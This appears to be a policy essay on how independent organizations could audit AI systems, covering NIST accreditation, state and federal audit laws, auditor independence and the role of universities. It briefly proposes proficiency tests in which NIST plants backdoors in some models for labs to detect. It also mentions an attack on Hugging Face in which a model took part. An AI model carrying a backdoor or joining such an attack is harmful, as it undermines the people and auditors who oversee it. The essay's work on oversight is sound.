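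Lane (2026) notes in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, that AI standards are at an early stage and often trail the technology. According to NIST's review, few projects of the main international committee on AI standards had dealt with measurement, and none with monitoring the effects of deployed systems on society. Lane adds that no shared method exists for measuring whether developing a standard increases innovation or trust. NIST could therefore accredit laboratories against an AI standard without knowing whether the standard does any good.

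Accreditation could start with what NIST can already check. Kalkar and colleagues suggest assessing an evaluator's expertise, record-keeping and protection against conflicts of interest now, and requiring particular methods only as researchers validate them. They would also limit each approval to one kind of work, so an evaluator approved to assess AI tutors wouldn't automatically be approved to assess hacking ability. They would let an evaluator report that it has too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't get a better result by withholding information.

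NIST could also test the laboratories that assess AI models. Forensic laboratories already take proficiency tests, in which they analyse samples for which the organizer knows the right answer. For AI, NIST could prepare 20 models, secretly plant a backdoor in about half of them, and ask each laboratory to say which ones. NIST already tests software that detects tampering with AI models, so it has experience with this. With a pass mark of 15 out of 20, a laboratory that guessed would pass about 2 percent of the time, and one that was right nine times in ten would pass about 99 percent of the time. The test would show whether a laboratory can find backdoors of that kind, but not whether it can judge the danger of a new model.

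### What the rules require

Several laws and bills use the term independent verification organization (IVO) for a private or nonprofit body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. The table shows the status of the main rules and proposals in late 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who is assessed | By whom | From when | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | Developers and users of AI that volunteer | IVOs designated by the state | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No |
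| California AB 1405 | Law | Organizations that use an AI auditor | Auditors on a state register | 1 January 2029 | Only the auditors have to register |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Large frontier developers, every year | An auditor hired by the developer | 1 January 2028 | Yes |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law | AI systems whose companies volunteer | Up to five IVOs approved by the state | Pilot enacted in May 2026 | No |
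| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier models, twice a year | IVOs licensed mainly by NIST's AI center | Not in force | Apparently, if enacted |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department | Not in force | Yes, if enacted |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Six companies | Auditors hired by the companies | Hiring due by the end of 2026 | No |
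| EU code of practice | In use | Developers of the most capable models that signed it | Outside evaluators appointed by the developer | August 2025 | Signing is optional, but the law behind the code is binding |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework and the first of its kind in the nation. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire an IVO to develop, sell or run an AI system. An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. A company can still choose the IVO it expects to be most lenient.

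The law also gives companies little reason to volunteer for assessment. Under an early version, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognized standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The change probably means fewer assessments, but it also prevents a careless company from relying on a lenient certificate to avoid liability.

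Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit in California from 2029 without registering, and the public will be able to report misconduct by auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apparently apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit is finished.

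Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that the California laws are groundwork for later audit requirements and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

Illinois requires outside audits under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that California and New York have similar safety laws without this requirement. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report.

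An auditor might be able to satisfy the Illinois law mostly by reading documents and interviewing staff, without testing a model. The law, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires an audit "of compliance" with its section on frontier developers, which includes a duty to publish a safety framework. Auditors are supposed to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but there are hardly any for frontier AI. The law also doesn't name anyone to decide which auditors are competent. California is building a system for approving auditors but doesn't require audits.

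Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection will run the state's small pilot. Companies whose systems pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organizations, quotes law professor Gillian Hadfield's summary of the model, in which the government sets safety outcomes, licensed experts check whether companies meet them, and companies choose to take part for the benefits. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary license.

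The Great American AI Act, a congressional discussion draft from June 2026, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct, so victims of a careless assessment couldn't sue the assessor. Small groups might not dare to assess a trillion-dollar company without some protection, but this version goes too far. The draft would also override some state AI laws, which could include Illinois's audits, depending on the final wording. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would have NIST's center develop evaluation standards and the Commerce Department license the IVOs. That bill has until early January to pass.

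The White House accord isn't legally enforceable, and Kalkar and colleagues warn that it could devalue independent verification by endorsing a system in which companies choose and pay their own examiners. Their worry is reasonable because people who hear "independently audited" may not ask who hired the auditor.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the European Union's code of practice. Those who sign the code promise to test their most capable models and to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test them too. The code makes exceptions when a model is about as safe as one already assessed, and when a developer has searched for qualified evaluators and can't find any. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment. This second exception is realistic, but it means that a shortage of evaluators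 weakens the rule.

### Private auditors or government laboratories?

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, to do most of the auditing. They doubt that governments alone would have the skills, staff and flexibility to keep up. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because they think testing only the model misses much of the risk, which can come from poor security or from how the company uses AI internally.

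An audit can mean anything from a quick reading of documents to a long investigation, so one proposal grades audits by level of assurance. At Level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At Level 2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4, which aren't feasible yet, would require even less trust in the company.

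The paper recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It also recommends that each finding list the conditions under which it stays valid and expire automatically when those conditions change. This suits AI much better than a five-year certificate. Legislatures could also use the levels to improve laws like the one in Illinois, by requiring a Level 2 audit instead of just "an audit". Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that audit AI companies or may want to, so they have an interest in a large market for audits.

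The Federation of American Scientists would instead have federally funded research and development centers check the government's reviews under Executive Order 14409. These centers are private organizations, often run by universities or nonprofits, that do long-term research for a government sponsor. The federation's four candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

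These centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and defense contracts. Their agreements with sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. They would assess models, and federal officials would still make the final decision, as in the government's program for approving cloud services. The Federation admits that another assessor would add time and cost but considers this manageable. The extra time could be hard to fit in, since the government has at most 30 days with a model.

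The proposal would probably catch technical mistakes in the NSA's standard or in how the NSA applies it. It would do less for independence from the government, because the Defense Department would designate the assessors, already pays them, and includes the NSA. Outsiders still couldn't read the results, though the Federation does suggest that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models.

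### Catastrophes or everyday harms?

The Illinois law and both federal proposals are about catastrophic risks. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill from Anthropic would have the government act only on an "imminent catastrophic risk" that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Under such a rule, an evaluator could do its job perfectly without ever examining a system that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants.

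Under one proposal, independent verification organizations (IVOs) would assess AI systems in the settings where people use them. The same model might draft emails in one company and screen job applicants in another, and only the second use may need an outside assessment. A finding would apply to one version in one setting, such as a particular hospital.

Assessing a deployed system requires information from both the developer, who knows how the model was built, and the user, who knows what happens in practice. When Michigan's state auditors examined an algorithm used by the unemployment agency, the agency depended on an outside software company for the data and couldn't provide complete and timely records. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want laws requiring developers to share information with assessors, under security rules.

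Most people are more likely to suffer from a bad hiring system than from an AI-assisted epidemic. But other regulators already cover some everyday harms, such as discrimination in hiring, and few can test whether a model helps with biological weapons.

The number of assessments also matters. If six frontier developers each needed two assessments a year, and each assessment took six people four months, as Apollo Research's project at OpenAI did, the work would require 24 full-time evaluators. If 10,000 hospitals, employers and public agencies each needed one month of an evaluator's time a year, the country would need more than 800. A law could start with the most serious decisions, such as those about medical treatment and public benefits, and add others as more evaluators qualify.

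### Which role suits NIST?

NIST should keep testing some models itself. It doesn't need developers' fees, it can use classified facilities, and it can work quickly, as the assessment of Kimi K3 showed. But its center tests American models only with their developers' consent, its budget of $10 million a year limits how much it can test, and the White House has already stopped it from publishing. If a country relied on NIST alone, the public would have no assessments to read whenever officials blocked publication.

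Writing test methods best fits NIST's skills and helps every other tester. However, companies can try to influence the methods, and a mistake in a widely used method affects everyone who follows it. California's process allows this influence but also provides some protection against it, because its working groups must include AI safety experts as well as engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may expose each other's self-serving proposals, but they also share an interest in easy tests. NIST publishes its drafts and the evidence behind them, which gives others a chance to object.

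Licensing would add capacity and make it harder to silence every assessor at once. If ten private assessors had a legal duty to publish, an order to NIST's center wouldn't stop them, although a government could still threaten their licenses. But the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover private auditors, so the public couldn't use it to request records from them. A good license would therefore require a public statement with each assessment. Kalkar and colleagues want that statement to report the result, what the assessor examined and the limits of the findings.

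They also argue that the body that licenses IVOs should not evaluate AI systems itself. If NIST's center tested a model and missed a danger that a licensed IVO then found, the center would have an incentive to question the IVO's competence. But an office that never tests anything may lose the ability to recognize good testing. The cryptography program handles this by separating the people who accredit laboratories from those who review reports. NIST could similarly put AI licensing in its existing accreditation program and leave testing to the center. The separation would be fairly weak at present, because the director of NIST is also the center's acting director.

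Licensing doesn't create evaluators, either. Kalkar and colleagues describe the current pool as small and closely tied to the developers, with shared friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Strict criteria might leave so few firms that developers couldn't risk offending one and regulators couldn't risk suspending one, while loose criteria would let in firms that sell easy passes. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid IVOs to sell advice to the companies they assess, because a firm that hopes to sell repairs has an incentive to find problems.

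Assessors also need their own computing. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's team analysed the Hugging Face attack using credits OpenAI donated and a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. A licensed assessor shouldn't have to rely on the company it is investigating for both its budget and its main tool.

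For the next few years, NIST would do best to write methods, run proficiency tests and keep a small testing team that rechecks a sample of other assessors' work. It could license assessors for narrow tasks once the methods for those tasks have proved reliable. A general license to declare frontier models safe would be premature, because no one yet knows how to measure their safety.

### What universities could do

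Universities can apply to become independent verification organizations (IVOs) in California, where SB 813 counts academic institutions among AI auditors. Some already have specialists in medicine, education and employment whom a security laboratory would lack. But an annual audit needs permanent staff, secure computers and people who can set aside other work when a developer is about to release a model. Professors and doctoral students have other duties. A university could set up a separate institute for audits, as MIT and Carnegie Mellon have done for defense research, though the institute might have to accept its sponsor's limits on publication.

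Universities also have conflicts of interest. A university that invests in an AI company or takes large gifts from one shouldn't assess that company's models, even if the researchers receive none of the money. Licensing rules should require universities to disclose such ties, as private firms do.

Training more evaluators would help every kind of assessor. Kalkar and colleagues want teams that combine technical attacks on a model with experimental design, interviewing and knowledge of the place where people use it. For a test of accessibility, for example, the team would include people with disabilities and would work in homes and workplaces. Few existing degrees cover all these skills, and no organization yet certifies AI evaluators. Universities could teach the courses while a separate body set the exams, so that universities wouldn't be certifying their own graduates. Many graduates would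 still work for developers, where some knowledge of independent evaluation would also be useful.

Universities may be most valuable for reviewing test methods. An accredited laboratory can follow a procedure correctly and still be wrong if the procedure doesn't work. Courts accepted bite-mark evidence for decades before a NIST review found that it lacked a sufficient scientific foundation. Academics could review AI tests the same way, by checking whether a model's score on a virology exam predicts how much the model helps people with laboratory work, or whether different teams reach the same conclusion about the same model. They could publish a negative result without losing a client, whereas a firm that sells the test would be slow to announce that it doesn't work.
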